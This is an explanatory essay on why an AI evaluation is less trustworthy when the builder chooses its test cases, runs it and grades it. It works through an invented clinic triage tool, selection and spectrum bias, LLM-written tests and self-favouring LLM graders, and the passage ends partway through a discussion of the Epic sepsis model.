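# Independence of AI system evaluation when the builder also selects the test cases

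## What does it mean for an AI evaluation to be independent?

An evaluation of an AI system tests how well the system does some task. People use the result to decide whether to buy, approve or rely on the system. The evaluation is independent to the extent that people other than the system's builder control it. The builder is whoever designs, trains, configures or prompts the system, whether a large company or one person. Very often the builder also writes the test. In a keynote summarised in Stanford HAI's *Strengthening AI Accountability Through Better Third Party Evaluations*, Rumman Chowdhury, chief executive of the evaluation group Humane Intelligence, described the standard practice: "companies write their own tests and they grade themselves".

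In a hospital, one person can both build an AI tool and evaluate it. Suppose a doctor's clinic receives patient messages through an online portal faster than staff can read them, and a few are urgent. She writes instructions for a commercial language model to mark each message urgent or not urgent. To test the tool, she picks 200 old messages, runs them through it, judges for herself which answers are right, and reports the result to the hospital committee that will decide whether to adopt it.

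The doctor is invented, but tools like hers exist. Shifa, Ali and Foulger (2025), in *Leveraging Large Language Models for Automating Outpatients' Message Classifications*, tested OpenAI's GPT-4o on real outpatient messages from a health system in central Illinois, using physicians' labels as the right answers. A survey of the field, *Clinical Communication Processing with Models Trained on LLM-Generated Synthetic Data* (2026), gives the same reason for such tools as the clinic had, which is that staff cannot read every incoming message in time. It also notes that shared collections of portal messages are hard to assemble because the messages are protected health information. So the people who can get test messages mostly work inside the hospital, and they include the doctor who built the tool.

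The committee has a problem even if everyone involved is honest, because it has only one number and the same person produced every part of it.

### The decisions inside an evaluation

Asking whether the doctor's evaluation is independent, yes or no, doesn't get very far, because an evaluation is a bundle of decisions and a different person can hold each one. The International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science, in *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026), advises testers to settle the purpose first, since it shapes everything afterwards. The network, a group of government AI institutes, then lists what a test protocol has to fix: which items to include, how to word the prompts, how to query the model and how to score the outputs. Add reporting, money and the final decision, and the doctor's evaluation comes apart roughly like this:

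- **What counts as success.** A tool that catches every urgent message will usually raise more false alarms, so somebody has to say how many misses and how many false alarms are acceptable. The committee could say so in advance. In the example the doctor chooses, and she can choose after seeing the results.
- **Which cases go into the test.** The person who decides this is the selector. The doctor picked 200 messages; a records clerk could have drawn 200 at random from last year's full list.
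- **Who runs the test.** This sounds clerical, but whoever runs it also controls the exact prompt, the version of the language model and the number of attempts.
- **Who grades.** The grader decides whether each output was right. Urgency is a medical judgement, and two other doctors could make it without seeing the tool's answers. The grader can also be a language model, which is now common. That doesn't take grading out of the builder's hands if she picks the model and writes its marking instructions.
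- **Who reports.** Somebody chooses which figures the committee sees, and whether it hears about the three earlier versions of the prompt that did worse.
- **Who pays.** Here it hardly comes up, because the doctor does the work in her evenings. An outside tester would need a budget, and whoever controls a budget can end a test.
- **Who decides on use.** The committee does, and this decision is out of the doctor's hands, provided she doesn't sit on it.

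Her evaluation is therefore independent only at its last step, the committee's decision. The committee is free to reject the tool, but everything it knows about the tool came from the builder.

In practice, the organization that designs an evaluation may not control the resources needed to run it. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (Adan, Wiaterek and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes design authority, which is control over the tasks, metrics and scoring, from infrastructure authority, which is control over computing power, funding, data and access to the model. In a 2025 joint test of AI agents, for instance, researchers from Kenya's AI Safety Institute built new tasks on fraud, phishing and impersonation, and translated test data into Kiswahili. Singapore and the United Kingdom led the exercise and its main testing, and Adan and colleagues found no record of Kenya running a model. Conversely,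 some participants run tests that others designed.

The doctor has nearly all the design authority over her test but much less control over the infrastructure. The language model's vendor can change or withdraw it. The International Medical Device Regulators Forum, through which national regulators coordinate, lists changes to the model as a risk in its draft *Technical Framework for Artificial Intelligence Life Cycle Management* (2026), because a device's performance can degrade when a third party alters the general-purpose model inside it.

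### Independent data and independent testers

Medical papers often use the word "independent", usually to describe data. Developers keep a separate test set because a system can do very well on the cases used to build it and badly on new ones. Under the fourth of the ten principles in IMDRF's *Good machine learning practice for medical device development* (2025), manufacturers should keep training and test data independent and look for hidden links between them through shared patients, sites or data collection methods. None of the ten principles calls for testers who are independent of the manufacturer.

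The doctor never trained a model, but the messages she used to develop her instructions served the same purpose as training data. She tried the instructions on some messages and changed the wording when she saw mistakes, and she may have pasted a few messages into the prompt as examples. If any of these messages are among the 200 in the test set, the test set isn't independent of the data used to build the tool.

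Now suppose she gets 200 messages from a hospital in another city, none of which she has seen before. She still chooses the messages, runs the tool, grades the answers and writes the report. Her data are independent, but she isn't an independent tester. Or suppose the hospital's quality department takes over the test and has two of its doctors grade the answers, but they draw the messages from the folder she used while adjusting her prompt. Independent testers are then using data that aren't independent, and the tool will probably look better than it is, even if they grade honestly.

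The term "external validation" causes most of the confusion. Riley, Archer and colleagues (2024), in *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 2)*, define it as evaluating a model's predictions in a different but relevant dataset that played no part in development. This definition doesn't specify who does the evaluating. Health Education England, in guidance on AI for the National Health Service, states that either the developer or a third party may carry out external validation. It lists local validation separately, as a further, limited check on patients at the site that will use the system.

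Even the strictest-sounding terms for independence can describe only the patients a model was tested on. *Beyond AUC* (2026), a guide for cancer doctors, divides external validation into types such as temporal (later patients at the same centre) and geographical (patients at other centres). *Machine learning approaches for risk prediction in aortic dissection* (2026), a review of 40 studies, counts two that tested a model on a "truly independent cohort", meaning patients from a different hospital or region. A hurried reader could easily think this means that outsiders tested the model.

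The two meanings can differ widely, as a review of AI models that predict heart disease shows. Cai, Cai and colleagues (2024), in *Artificial intelligence in the risk prediction models of cardiovascular disease*, searched the literature up to July 2021 and found 486 models, of which they classed 106 as external validations. In every case, the investigators who built the model also validated it, in the same article. Outsiders sometimes run such studies too. *Evaluation of clinical prediction models (part 1)* cites one in which Collins and Altman tested QRISK2 and the Framingham score, two established calculators of heart risk. The term "external validation" covers both that study and the 106 in the review.

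External validation also has a limited scope, whoever does it. IMDRF's draft framework distinguishes it from clinical evaluation, which covers the whole device, its intended users and how it fits into their work. The doctor's tool might sort another hospital's messages perfectly and still fail if nurses ignore its flags.

### Technical, managerial and financial independence

Suppose the committee asks the quality department for a second test. How independent is the department? Software engineers have long broken that question into parts. The National Academies' *Independent Verification and Validation of Critical Software*, from a review of the Space Shuttle's software, describes their approach, which also applies quite well to the hospital.

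Technical independence means that the testers took no part in building the system and form their own understanding of the problem. The quality department's doctors would decide for themselves what makes a message urgent instead of borrowing the builder's list. They would also use their own tools, because if they borrowed the builder's script for feeding in messages and counting the answers, a bug in it would affect both tests. The National Academies committee accepted that testers must sometimes share tools with developers, but it wanted the testers to run extra checks on any shared tools.

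Managerial independence means that the testers answer to someone outside the development project. They decide which parts of the system to examine, which methods and schedule to follow, and which problems to pursue. The committee added that the testers should ideally present their findings to the developers and to management at the same time, so that nobody can soften the findings before management sees them.

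Financial independence means that someone outside the project controls the testers' budget. If the doctor's innovation grant pays for the quality department's hours, she can end the test by spending the money on something else, perhaps for good reasons.

An evaluator can have one kind of independence without another. At NASA's Johnson Space Center, the safety and quality office was managerially independent of the Shuttle programme because it reported to the centre's director. But the programme provided part of the money for the office's safety and quality work, so the office was not financially independent. Safety standards use such differences to define grades of independence.

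It also matters whether testers appear independent. In *Guiding Principles of IV&V*, Malaysia's public-sector digital agency, Jabatan Digital Negara, follows the engineering standard IEEE 1012 in asking outside testers for all three kinds of independence, "both in reality and perceptions". If the head of the quality department is married to the doctor, the committee will discount even a flawless test.

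### Impartiality, competence and third parties

ISO/IEC's *Conformity assessment* (2020), the international vocabulary for testing and certification, defines independence as freedom from the control or authority of another person or organisation. It defines impartiality as objectivity about the outcome, which can be read as freedom from bias or from conflicts of interest. A junior doctor whom the tool's builder supervises is not independent, but may be impartial because they don't care whether the tool passes. A colleague in another department, outside the builder's authority, is independent but would not be impartial if they hoped for a share in the publication.

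Not every standard separates independence from impartiality. The European Union Agency for Railways' *Impartiality*, a glossary entry that quotes an older ISO/IEC standard, lists independence among the terms that help convey impartiality. The distinction is still useful because an organisation chart can show who controls whom, but not what result people hope for.

Competence is also separate from independence. In *Frontier AI Auditing*, a proposal for outside checks on leading AI companies, Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026) want auditors to have both independence and deep expertise, and treat each as something an auditor can lack. An accountancy firm with no ties to the hospital may not notice that "my calf has been swollen since the flight" could describe a dangerous blood clot. The doctor would notice at once, and she may well be the most competent judge of her own tool, which is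 part of why these cases are hard. Adan and colleagues, however, count the practical ability to run and repeat tests, and the means to keep doing so, as conditions of independence itself.

Definitions of "third party" also differ. In ISO/IEC's vocabulary, a first party provides the thing under test, a second party has a user's interest in it, and a third party is independent of the provider and has no user interest. A consultant whom the doctor hires and directs is still a first party. Kim, Kuehnert and colleagues (2026), in *Toward Third-Party Assurance of AI Systems*, ask only that assessors be external to the team that designs, develops and deploys the system. The hospital's quality department could qualify as a third party by their definition but could hardly qualify by ISO/IEC's, since the hospital both provides the tool and wants to use it.

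### Verification, validation, audit and assurance

In engineering, verification means checking whether a system matches its specification, and validation means checking whether it serves its purpose. If the doctor specified that the tool must flag every message mentioning chest pain, checking that it does is verification, and checking that it meets the clinic's need to find urgent patients in time is validation. Medical researchers, however, call almost any test of a model on patient data a validation. Brundage and colleagues use verification to mean confirming that a specific claim is true. A verifier in this sense is a party other than the builder who checks the builder's claims, by running new tests or by examining the builder's own tests.

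Brundage and colleagues use "audit" to mean a systematic examination of an organisation's activities, records, technologies and claims by a qualified party. Kim and colleagues use it more narrowly, for a check on a system's outcomes, done mostly after deployment and to find fault. They reserve "assurance" for work that also covers how the system is built, continues throughout its life and aims to improve it. They acknowledge that other researchers call much of this work auditing, so a report's label is a poor guide to what its authors examined.

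### The basic measures of accuracy

Suppose 20 of the doctor's 200 messages are urgent by the reference standard, the best available determination of the right answer for each case. The tool flags 18 of those 20 and 9 of the 180 messages that are not urgent.

Sensitivity, the share of truly urgent messages that the tool catches, is 90% (18 out of 20). Specificity, the share of non-urgent messages that it correctly leaves alone, is 95% (171 out of 180). Overall accuracy is 94.5% (189 out of 200), but a tool that never flagged anything would score 90%. The committee should therefore care more about sensitivity and specificity, and probably most about the two urgent messages that the tool missed.

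Many systems produce a score instead of a yes or no. If the tool rated urgency from 0 to 100, the doctor would have to choose a threshold for flagging messages. Lowering it would catch more urgent messages but raise more false alarms. The receiver operating characteristic (ROC) curve plots sensitivity against the false-alarm rate (one minus specificity) at every possible threshold. The area under the curve, often written AUROC, is the probability that a randomly chosen urgent message scores higher than a randomly chosen non-urgent one, with ties counting half. With 20 urgent and 180 non-urgent messages, there are 3,600 such pairs. If the urgent message scores higher in 3,312 of them and there are no ties, the area is 0.92. Coin-flipping would give about 0.5, and perfect ranking gives 1. Because the area doesn't depend on any one threshold, the committee can't use it to work out how many urgent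 messages the tool will miss at the threshold the clinic uses.

All these figures are estimates from a sample, and a confidence interval shows how much they could vary by chance. For 18 out of 20, a standard method (Wilson's) gives a 95% interval of about 70% to 97%. If the doctor repeated the exercise on many fresh random samples, about 95% of the intervals she calculated would contain the true sensitivity. Her interval is wide because only 20 of the 200 messages were urgent, and sensitivity is calculated from those alone. Riley and colleagues give examples of how sample size affects the interval. A model of death after a heart attack, which they tested on 38,642 patients, had an area of 0.81, with an interval from 0.80 to 0.82. A model of breast cancer recurrence, with 686 patients, had a value of 0.71 on a version of the same measure, with an interval from 0.65 to 0.76.

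Such an interval is calculated as if the cases were drawn at random from those the system will handle, but the doctor chose hers. The interval therefore doesn't account for any error her selection introduced, and choosing 2,000 messages the same way would narrow the interval without reducing that error.

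## How does a builder's choice of test cases distort the result?

A builder can get a flattering score without being dishonest. Suppose a doctor has built a system that flags urgent patient messages, and she picks 200 of last year's portal messages to test it. She skips one that reads "same as last time, please call me" because she can't tell whether it was urgent without opening the chart, and a test message with no clear right answer seems useless. She also skips a message that breaks off mid-sentence and another that refers to a missing photograph. To find enough urgent messages, she searches for "chest pain" and "can't breathe", which turns up textbook emergencies but misses less obvious ones, such as a patient whose calf has been swollen since a flight.

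Each choice is reasonable on its own. But patients will still send vague, unfinished and oddly worded messages, and the tool probably does worse on those than on the ones she kept.

Medical researchers call this problem spectrum bias when it occurs in studies of diagnostic tests. A textbook chapter, *Critical appraisal of studies of diagnostic test accuracy*, warns against recruiting people with a disease separately from people without it, because the recruits' diagnoses tend to be more clear-cut than those in ordinary practice. Yet all eight studies in *Diagnostic accuracy of ultrasound for dysphagia in neurological disorders including stroke*, a review of a test for swallowing problems, recruited this way and left out the patients who were hard to diagnose. Enrolling patients consecutively, as they arrive, would avoid the choice, but *Diagnostic accuracy of OCTA and OCT for myopic choroidal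 neovascularisation*, a review of eye scans, found that only two of its five studies had done so.

The bias doesn't always appear. *Diagnostic performance of Xpert-based assays for spinal tuberculosis* pooled the results of nine studies of a rapid tuberculosis test, then dropped the four with specially recruited controls, and the overall results hardly changed. The interval for sensitivity in the remaining five ran from 59% to 92%, so there could still be a moderate bias. A hand-picked sample can still give roughly the right answer, and simple arithmetic shows when it will.

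### The size of the error

Divide the clinic's urgent messages into groups, such as typical and atypical ones. For each group g, let p_g be its share of the urgent messages that the clinic really receives, q_g its share of the urgent messages in the test set, and s_g the tool's sensitivity on that group. The true sensitivity is an average of the group sensitivities, weighted by the true shares:

true sensitivity = Σ p_g s_g

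The test uses the same group sensitivities but weights them by the test set's shares. Leaving aside luck in which particular messages end up in each group, the result is:

measured sensitivity = Σ q_g s_g

Subtracting the first from the second gives the error due to selection:

error = Σ (q_g − p_g) s_g

Suppose the tool catches 95% of typical urgent messages and 60% of atypical ones. If 20% of the clinic's urgent messages are atypical, the tool's true sensitivity is 0.80 × 0.95 + 0.20 × 0.60, or 88%. If only 5% of the urgent messages in the doctor's test set are atypical, the measured sensitivity will be 0.95 × 0.95 + 0.05 × 0.60, or about 93%.

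The five-point difference matters because of the additional misses. The tool will miss 120 of every 1,000 urgent messages, while the doctor's figure implies 67 or 68.

With two groups, the error is the product of two gaps, (0.20 − 0.05) × (0.95 − 0.60), or 5.25 percentage points. The first gap is how far the test set under-represents the difficult messages, and the second is how much worse the tool does on them. If either gap is zero, there is no error. Even a badly unrepresentative test set therefore causes no error when the tool handles every kind of message equally well, which may be what happened with the tuberculosis test.

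In the extreme case, the builder leaves a group out completely. If the doctor's test set has no atypical messages, the measured sensitivity is 95%. A conscientious builder who made half of her urgent test messages atypical would instead measure 77.5%, which understates the tool's sensitivity. The same formula works for specificity, with groups of non-urgent messages. Leaving out the non-urgent messages that sound alarming will make false alarms look rarer than they are.

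The doctor can't calculate her own error from her test results. She would need the true shares of typical and atypical messages, which come from the messages she didn't pick, and a decent estimate of sensitivity on atypical messages. Only 5% of the 20 urgent messages in her test set are atypical, so that estimate would rest on a single message.

Her 95% interval for 18 out of 20, about 70% to 97%, was wide enough to include the true 88%. If she collects 400 urgent messages with the same 5% share of atypical ones and the tool catches 373, the interval is about 90% to 95%, which excludes the true value. With 3,730 out of 4,000, it narrows to between 92% and 94%. Both of these estimates are about five points too high, though the larger study looks far more convincing.

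### How a selection rule moved accuracy on ImageNet

The shares and sensitivities in the clinic example are made up. A 2019 experiment measured how much a selection rule can matter, using image classifiers that are now long out of date.

ImageNet is a large collection of labelled photographs that was for years the standard test of image recognition. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, tried to recreate its test set by following the original procedure. They gathered new candidate photographs from Flickr and showed each to at least ten paid online workers, who picked the images that matched a given label, such as "goldfish". An image's selection frequency is the share of workers who picked it, and a low value usually means that the image is confusing.

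They then built three test sets of 10,000 images from the same pool, changing only the rule for choosing among the candidates. They also checked the sets by hand and removed any wrongly labelled images.

| Rule for choosing images | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
|---|---|---|
| Match the original test set's selection frequencies | 0.73 | −11.8 points |
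| Take images with a frequency of at least 0.7 | 0.85 | −3.2 points |
| Take the ten highest-frequency images for each label | 0.93 | +2.1 points |

The rule alone changed average accuracy by about 14 points, roughly the spread among all the neural networks tested, excluding AlexNet (a landmark model from 2012) and the models tuned to match it. Sampling error can't explain the change, since with 10,000 images the 95% confidence interval is at most one point either way.

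The models ranked in nearly the same order on the new test sets as on the original. (The more accurate models, which were mostly the later ones, also lost slightly less accuracy than the others. That was the main reason Recht and colleagues doubted that years of repeated testing on the old images had caused the drop.) A hospital that runs five tools on the same imperfect cases may therefore learn which is best, even if it can't trust any of the five scores. A reliable ranking doesn't help the doctor's committee, which has only one tool and needs to know how many urgent messages that tool will miss.

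The first rule was meant to match the originals, but the new images were harder. *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* (Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues, 2020) traced most of the drop to noise in the workers' ratings. Ten workers can only roughly estimate how recognisable a photograph is, so some confusing photographs get a high score by luck. The Flickr pool probably contained more confusing images than ImageNet, which had already been filtered, so more of them got into the new set by luck. When Engstrom and colleagues showed each image to 40 workers, the average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original set and 80.7% for the new one. After they corrected for this bias, only 3.6 (±1.5) points of the 11.7-point drop remained unexplained.

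Their correction weakens the original claim that the classifiers generalised badly, but I think it makes the case about selection stronger.

 

Careful researchers who tried to match the difficulty of an existing test set made the new set harder by accident, even though they had a measurement of difficulty for every image. The doctor has no such measurement for her messages, so she could more easily misjudge how hard her test set is.

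### Testing only what the builder expected

The doctor could instead list the kinds of urgent message her tool should catch and find a few examples of each. The test set would then include only the kinds she thought of, even though this method feels more systematic than searching for "chest pain". She probably left the other kinds out of the tool's instructions too.

*Why Software Testing Is Sometimes Ineffective* (Teasley, Leventhal and colleagues, 1994) reports two experiments on this habit, in which people with different levels of expertise tested programs. They mostly tested the functions that the specification described and neglected what it left out. *Positive test bias in software testing among professionals*, a review by Leventhal, Teasley and colleagues, puts the imbalance at about four tests designed to show that the program works for every test that challenges it. When skilled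 computer scientists had no specification, they made one up and tested against it. The doctor is in much the same position if nobody has written down what "urgent" means.

Leventhal, Teasley and Rohlman (1994), in *Analyses of factors related to positive test bias in software testing*, varied the testers' expertise, the completeness of the specification and whether the program contained errors. They found the bias in every condition, and greater expertise and more complete specifications only partly reduced it.

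In a later experiment, the neglected tests found more errors on average than the others. Čaušević, Punnekkat and Sundmark, in *Quality of Testing in Test Driven Development*, had 14 master's students each write a program to score a bowling game, along with tests for it, and then ran each student's tests on all the other students' programs. The 146 positive tests, which checked stated requirements, exposed 226 errors, while the 71 negative tests, which checked situations the requirements didn't mention, exposed 348, or about three times as many per test. The experiment was small, and what counts as an "error" in a situation the requirements don't mention partly depends on what the test's writer thought should happen. But the students' own tests had run about 96% of the statements in their programs, so a common measure of thoroughness didn't reveal the errors they missed.

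Testers can distort the result this way without wanting a particular outcome. Klayman and Ha (1987), in *Confirmation, Disconfirmation, and Information in Hypothesis Testing*, argued that much of what psychologists call confirmation bias is a general strategy of checking the cases where one expects a "yes". Salman, Turhan and colleagues (2023), in *Confirmation bias and time pressure*, repeated an earlier experiment three times and combined the results. Testers again favoured cases that fitted the specification, and time pressure increased the imbalance. This may affect a doctor who tests her tool in the evenings, after clinic, because she is probably short of time.

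### Setting the pass mark after seeing the results

Even with a fair set of messages, the doctor can distort the result by deciding what counts as success after she has run the test. If her tool gives an urgency score, she might try several thresholds and report the one that works best. Seven of the eight swallowing studies chose their thresholds from their own results.

*Data-Driven Cutoff Selection for the Patient Health Questionnaire-9 Depression Screening Tool* measured how choosing a cutoff and testing it on the same people distorts accuracy estimates for a widely used depression questionnaire. The researchers drew many samples from a larger population and found the best-performing cutoff in each. The best cutoff for the whole population was a score of 8 or higher, but in samples of 100 people it ranged from 2 to 21. Using each sample's own best cutoff overstated sensitivity by an average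 of 6.4 percentage points in samples of 100 and 1.8 points in samples of 1,000. When the researchers fixed the cutoff at 8 beforehand, the average estimates agreed with the population values.

Unlike with selection, a larger sample helps here, because the best threshold in a large sample depends less on luck. The doctor has only 20 urgent messages. Besides adjusting the threshold, she can decide that a message which needed a call within two days wasn't really urgent, or lead her report with specificity because sensitivity was poor. Rewriting the prompt and retesting on the same messages creates a related bias, which matters most when a tool has already failed once.

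### Grading with the tool's answer in view

Suppose the doctor grades the messages while she can see the tool's answers. She decides that one of the two urgent messages the tool missed could have waited until Monday, and that one of its nine false alarms was urgent. Both decisions are defensible. There are still 20 urgent messages, but the tool has now caught 19 of them, so its sensitivity rises from 90% to 95%.

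Her mistake was to reconsider only the messages that she and the tool labelled differently. She may well have mislabelled some of the others, but nothing prompted her to check them.

Knowing the expected answer can also change what an expert sees. Norman, Brooks and colleagues (1992), in *The correlation of feature identification and category judgments in diagnostic radiology*, gave radiologists difficult X-ray films with made-up clinical histories, some pointing to a lung infection and some to a healthy patient. The histories affected the diagnoses and also which features the radiologists reported on the films.

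Clinical trials give some idea of the effect's size. *Empirical Evidence of Study Design Biases in Randomized Trials* compared trials whose outcome assessors knew each patient's treatment (unblinded) with trials whose assessors didn't (blinded). For subjective yes-or-no outcomes, the odds ratios in the unblinded trials were on average 0.64 times those in the blinded ones, which made the treatments look better. When the analysis mixed objective and subjective outcomes, there was almost no difference (a ratio of 1.01). A more recent review, *The impact of blinding on trial results*, concluded from comparisons within the same trials that unblinded assessors probably exaggerate benefits. These numbers don't carry over directly to AI tools, but urgency is a judgement, much closer to a subjective outcome than to an objective one such as death.

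### Blind spots that separate people share

A colleague who labels the messages without seeing the tool's answers would avoid that problem. But if the colleague trained in the same specialty and works in the same clinic, the two doctors may misjudge the same messages.

Software engineers met this problem when they tried to make critical systems safer with N-version programming, in which several teams write the same program separately and a majority vote decides each output. The method works best if the programs fail on different inputs. In *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986), Knight and Leveson tested whether they do. Students at two American universities wrote 27 versions of a program that decides from radar data whether to launch an interceptor missile. The students were told not to discuss the work with each other, and each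 program had to pass 200 random tests before it entered the experiment.

Knight and Leveson then ran all 27 programs on a million random inputs and compared the outputs with those of a well-tested reference version. Six programs never failed, and 23 were right more than 99.9% of the time. But two or more programs failed together much more often than they would have by chance, and on some inputs eight failed at once. The programmers gave strikingly similar answers when asked which parts of the problem they had found hardest. Some advocates of N-version programming attacked the study, and Knight and Leveson responded in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment* that the critics had misdescribed it.

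Forty years later, Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with AI coding agents instead of students. They tried 69 combinations of agent, model and programming language, and 48 of the resulting programs passed the entry test. On a million inputs, at least two programs failed on the same input 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if their failures had been independent. Many of the shared failures came from difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification.

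Voting still helped. A single program failed 387 times per million inputs on average, and a group of three voting by majority failed 131 times. Most groups of three never failed. If programs with that average failure rate had failed independently, though, a majority vote of three would have failed less than once per million inputs. A second opinion therefore helps, but much less than a calculation based on independence would suggest. In the clinic, the word "urgent" is the ambiguous part of the specification, so two doctors' errors are most likely to coincide there.

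### When language models write the tests

The doctor may be tempted to have a language model write her test messages, since real ones are confidential and examples of rare emergencies take a long time to find. Most of the evidence on model-written tests comes from software, and it suggests that models have inherited the human tendency to test expected cases. Shi, Luo and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Coverage and Mutation*, examined 14,320 tests written by four language models. The tests concentrated on normal inputs and expected sequences of events, even for simple functions. The models handled boundary cases well when they could infer them directly from the material they were given, but struggled otherwise.

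The distortion gets worse when the model writing the tests is shown what it is testing. In *Evaluating and Mitigating the Misguidance Effect of Buggy Code* (2026), researchers gave models faulty code and asked for tests. Only about 3% of the tests failed on the faulty version and passed on the corrected one, as a useful test should. Many did the reverse, so the fault counted as correct behaviour. If the doctor pastes her tool's instructions into a prompt and asks for test messages, the model may similarly use her instructions as the definition of urgency.

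Model-written tests can also catch many bugs. *LLM vs. Human Unit Tests* (2026) reports that they caught 69% of 29 real historical bugs, while the projects' existing human-written tests caught 17%. But the models were given relevant context at the point where someone was fixing the bug, and the human tests were general-purpose. In *How effective are traditional test criteria at detecting bugs* (2026), by contrast, model-written tests caught at most about 30% of the faults in model-written code, even when researchers supplied inputs that triggered the faults and a description of the intended behaviour. So models can write effective tests when someone already knows roughly where the problem is, but a builder choosing test cases usually doesn't know that.

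A further problem arises when the model that writes the test is also the model under test. Xu, Agrawal and colleagues (2025), in *When LLMs Benchmark Themselves*, studied this mainly in machine translation. They found that a model scored too well both on test material it had written and when it graded itself. The two effects together were larger than either alone, and large enough that each model ranked itself first. Asking for varied material didn't solve the problem, because each model's texts still shared a recognisable style. The pattern isn't universal, since *Silencer* (2025) found that model-written benchmarks underrate some models.

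### When language models grade the answers

A language model can grade thousands of answers cheaply, and a builder worried about bias can choose a different model from the one inside the tool, but the two may still make the same mistakes. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) compared models' answers on large public benchmarks and found that when two models are both wrong, they often give the same wrong answer. Two models from different companies, with no publicly stated connection, gave the same answer on more than 99% of the questions that both got wrong. More accurate models had more closely correlated errors, so better models may not be better checks on one another.

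Adding more models has limited benefit. When models failed a question in *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026), they chose the same wrong option 87% of the time on average. A majority vote of 15 models scored 84.3%, below the best single model's 90.5%, although 98.4% of the questions were answered correctly by at least one of the 15.

*Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026) estimates how much independence a panel of graders loses when their errors are correlated. If k graders' errors have an average correlation of r, the panel is equivalent to about k / (1 + (k − 1)r) independent graders. The nine models' errors had an average correlation of 0.391, so the panel was equivalent to about 9 / (1 + 8 × 0.391), or 2.18, independent graders. The panel was unanimously wrong on 51 of 1,000 items, whereas fewer than one such item would be expected if the errors were independent.

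Models also tend to favour their own answers. This bias is hard to measure because a model's own answer may in fact be better. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) lists several studies that try to separate bias from real differences in quality. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, compared how a model ranked its own answer with how other models ranked the same answer. Every model placed its own answer higher than the others did, and favoured answers from its own model family by about as much. Hiding the models' names made almost no difference, and if anything the bias was slightly smaller when the names were visible.

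Detailed marking instructions don't reliably stop models from favouring their own output either. *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that the favouritism persisted when models marked against a fixed list of criteria, though its size varied a lot. Among the texts that each grader found most predictable, the favouritism ratio, where 1 means none, was 1.48 for programming tasks but only 1.03 for HealthBench, a set of health questions.

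The bias can extend to machine-written work in general. *On the Effectiveness of LLM-as-a-judge for Code Generation and Summarization* (2025) found that model graders systematically underrated code written by people and tended to overrate code written by models. A clinic that used a model to compare AI-drafted replies with its nurses' replies might therefore get results that unfairly favor the AI.

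### One model in every role

Now suppose the doctor uses one commercial model to help write the tool's instructions, run the tool, write extra test messages and grade the results. A kidney transplant patient writes, "I ran out of the white capsules on Friday." The clinic's nurses would recognise an emergency, because those capsules stop the patient's body from rejecting the kidney. The tool has only the text of the message and doesn't flag it. The grader, working from the same text, also classes it as not urgent and marks the tool's answer as correct. The model is also unlikely to have written a test message like this one and labelled it urgent.

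The effect on the reported figure is easy to work out. Let s be the tool's sensitivity on the test messages, and c the share of its misses that the grader also takes for non-urgent. Those messages disappear from the count of urgent ones. If the grader makes no other mistakes, then:

reported sensitivity = s / (s + (1 − s)(1 − c))

If a tool's true sensitivity is 88%, its measured sensitivity will be 88% when the grader shares none of its errors and about 94% when the grader shares half of them. When the grader shares all of them, the measured sensitivity will be 100%, regardless of the true value.

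Errors that the grader shares with the tool add to the selection error. With only 5% atypical messages in the test set, the measured sensitivity was already 93% instead of 88%. If the grader also makes half of the tool's remaining errors, those go uncounted and the reported figure rises to 96.5%. The committee then reads that the tool misses 3.5% of urgent messages, when it really misses 12%.

The figure of one half is an illustration. A grader from another company would probably share fewer of the tool's errors, but the studies of correlated errors give little reason to expect that it would share none. The doctor can't measure the real share by running more messages through the same models, because their shared errors look exactly like correct answers. She needs someone who can recognise the urgent messages that the models miss, such as a nurse with the chart open.

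## How far do clinical results fall when someone else runs the test?

Measuring how far builders' figures are off in practice requires systems that both the builder and an outsider have tested, and medicine has fewer of these than one might expect. Differences between the two results are also hard to interpret, because the outsider usually tests on different patients, often defines the disease differently, and sometimes uses a newer version of the system. Any of these can lower the score even if the builder chose its cases fairly.

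The most useful example is a sepsis prediction tool, because several teams have tested it and some changed only one thing at a time.

### The Epic sepsis model

Sepsis is a severe reaction to infection in which the patient's organs start to fail. Early treatment saves lives, so hospitals want a warning before the signs are obvious. In 2018 Epic Systems, a leading supplier of electronic health records to US hospitals, released a model that scores each patient's risk of sepsis from 0 to 100 and updates the score several times an hour. Staff get an alert when the score reaches a threshold the hospital sets. According to Healthcare Innovation's *Sparking Debate, Researchers Question Validity of Epic's Sepsis Prediction Model*, Epic based the model on more than 400,000 patient encounters at three health systems. The company reported an area under the curve between 0.76 and 0.83.

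In 2021, researchers at the University of Michigan published a test of the model on 38,455 stays at their own hospital, and the area under the curve was only 0.63. *Systematic Review and Meta-analysis of Externally Validated Epic Clinical Decision Support Tools* (Patel, Crusco and colleagues, 2026) lists the other results at Michigan's alert threshold of 6. Sensitivity was 33%, so the model missed two thirds of the patients with sepsis. It raised alerts on 18% of all stays, and only 12% of those alerts were right (the positive predictive value).

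Epic disputed the study in a statement quoted by Jercich in *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power*. It said the researchers had picked a low threshold, suited to a team that wants to check many patients, and had left out the tuning a hospital should do before switching the model on. The threshold doesn't explain the gap. Epic itself recommended a threshold between 5 and 8, and the threshold doesn't affect the area under the curve. Raising it could only have lowered the 33% sensitivity. The complaint about tuning is harder to dismiss, and later tests provide some evidence on it.

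The researchers and Epic used the same patients to argue opposite points. The model had flagged 183 people with sepsis whose doctors hadn't given them antibiotics in time. The researchers thought this was a poor result, since it was 7% of the 2,552 patients with sepsis. Epic pointed out that staff might otherwise have missed these people.

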